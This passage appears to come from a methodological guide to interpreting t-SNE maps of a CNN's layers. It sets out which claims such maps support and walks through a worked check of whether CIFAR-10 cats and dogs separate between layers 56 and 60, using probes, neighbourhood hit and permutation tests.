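| Claim | What a t-SNE map contributes | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The classes separate at this layer | Evidence that few images have near neighbours from other classes | Neighbourhood hit in the layer itself and probe accuracy on held-out images, compared with the pixels and an untrained network |
| This class is tighter than that one | Almost nothing, because t-SNE adapts to local density | Average distance within each class in the layer, divided by a typical distance between images |
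| These two classes are similar | Weak evidence if the groups touch or mix, very little if they are merely side by side | Share of near neighbours from the other class, distance between class means, and the probe's confusion matrix |
| This class has subtypes | A hypothesis worth testing | Other seeds and perplexities, the images themselves, and a property recorded independently of the map |
| This image is an outlier | A hint that its neighbours belong to another class, but little about how isolated it is | Its distance to its nearest neighbours in the layer, compared with the same distance for other images, and a look at its label |

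*Joint Characterization of Multiscale Information in High Dimensional Data* (2021) tests the claims about tightness and similarity by applying t-SNE to an image of diagonal stripes, each with a single brightness. t-SNE grouped the pixels of each stripe correctly but put the groups in an arbitrary order. It also spread out pixels with identical values, so even a group with no internal variation had some width in the map.

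A test of the claim about subtypes can easily be circular. If a map splits an even cloud of dog images into left and right halves, a probe trained to tell the halves apart would probably do well, because the two groups lie on different sides of the cloud. A permutation test would also give a tiny p-value. Neither result is evidence of a gap between the groups. A better test is to label the images by a visible feature, such as a light or dark background, without looking at the map, and then check whether the layer groups them by that feature.

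### A worked check: cats and dogs between layers 56 and 60

In Hoyt and Owen's maps of CIFAR-10, cats and dogs are joined at layer 56 and separate at layer 60. A check of whether they really separate between these layers should include the ten scores before softmax, because layer 60 is the softmax output. It should also include an earlier layer, such as 52, to show whether the change had already begun.

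1. Fix the images and measures before looking at new maps. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs among its test images, none of which the network trained on.
2. Draw maps of all ten classes at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, with five random starts and one PCA start. At four stages of the network, this makes 72 maps. Record how many show cats and dogs as separate groups, and keep all of them.
3. Compare each map with its layer. Count how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in the layer are still among its ten nearest in the map.
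4. Compute the neighbourhood hit in the layer itself with k = 10, using only the cats and dogs.
5. Train a probe to tell cats from dogs on half of the 2,000 images, test it on the other half, then swap the halves.
6. Run a permutation test on the neighbourhood hit at each stage. If layer 56 passes, it already separates the two classes to some extent, even though the map shows them joined.
7. Test the change between stages separately. Divide the images into eight groups of 125 cats and 125 dogs, repeat step 4 within each group, and apply the paired test described earlier to the eight differences. Do the same for the probe's accuracy in each group.

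A change that appears at only one perplexity or from one starting position is not worth explaining. If it appears in most of the maps, the verdict depends on the measurements in the layers:

| Neighbourhood hit after layer 56 | Probe accuracy after layer 56 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rises before softmax | Rises | The late steps make cats and dogs easier to tell apart and move them away from each other |
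| Rises before softmax | High and steady | A flat boundary already separated them, and the late steps only changed which images are neighbours |
| Rises only at softmax | High and steady | Softmax produced the visible gap |
| Steady throughout | Steady | The maps exaggerated the change, and the claim fails |

A claim that accuracy is steady across layers needs a stated margin, because a test that finds no difference may have used too few images to detect one. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error for 2,000 images is about 0.8 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an improvement of half a point but would clearly show one of five points.

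A rise in probe accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that the classes have become more linearly separable. If only linear steps lie between layer 56 and the scores before softmax, any flat boundary in the scores corresponds to a flat boundary in layer 56, so the best possible linear probe on the scores can't beat the best one on layer 56. A trained probe might still do better on the scores, because it has only ten inputs to learn from instead of hundreds, and the network used 50,000 training images to learn how to compute those ten.

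The second or third verdict is more likely than the first, since the accuracy of Hoyt and Owen's probe was nearly flat after layer 30. But that probe covered all ten classes. Cats and dogs are a fifth of the images, so a five-point rise in their accuracy would raise the total by only one point. Settling the question for this network requires a separate probe for cats and dogs, and a claim about VGG networks in general would require the same check on several trained copies.
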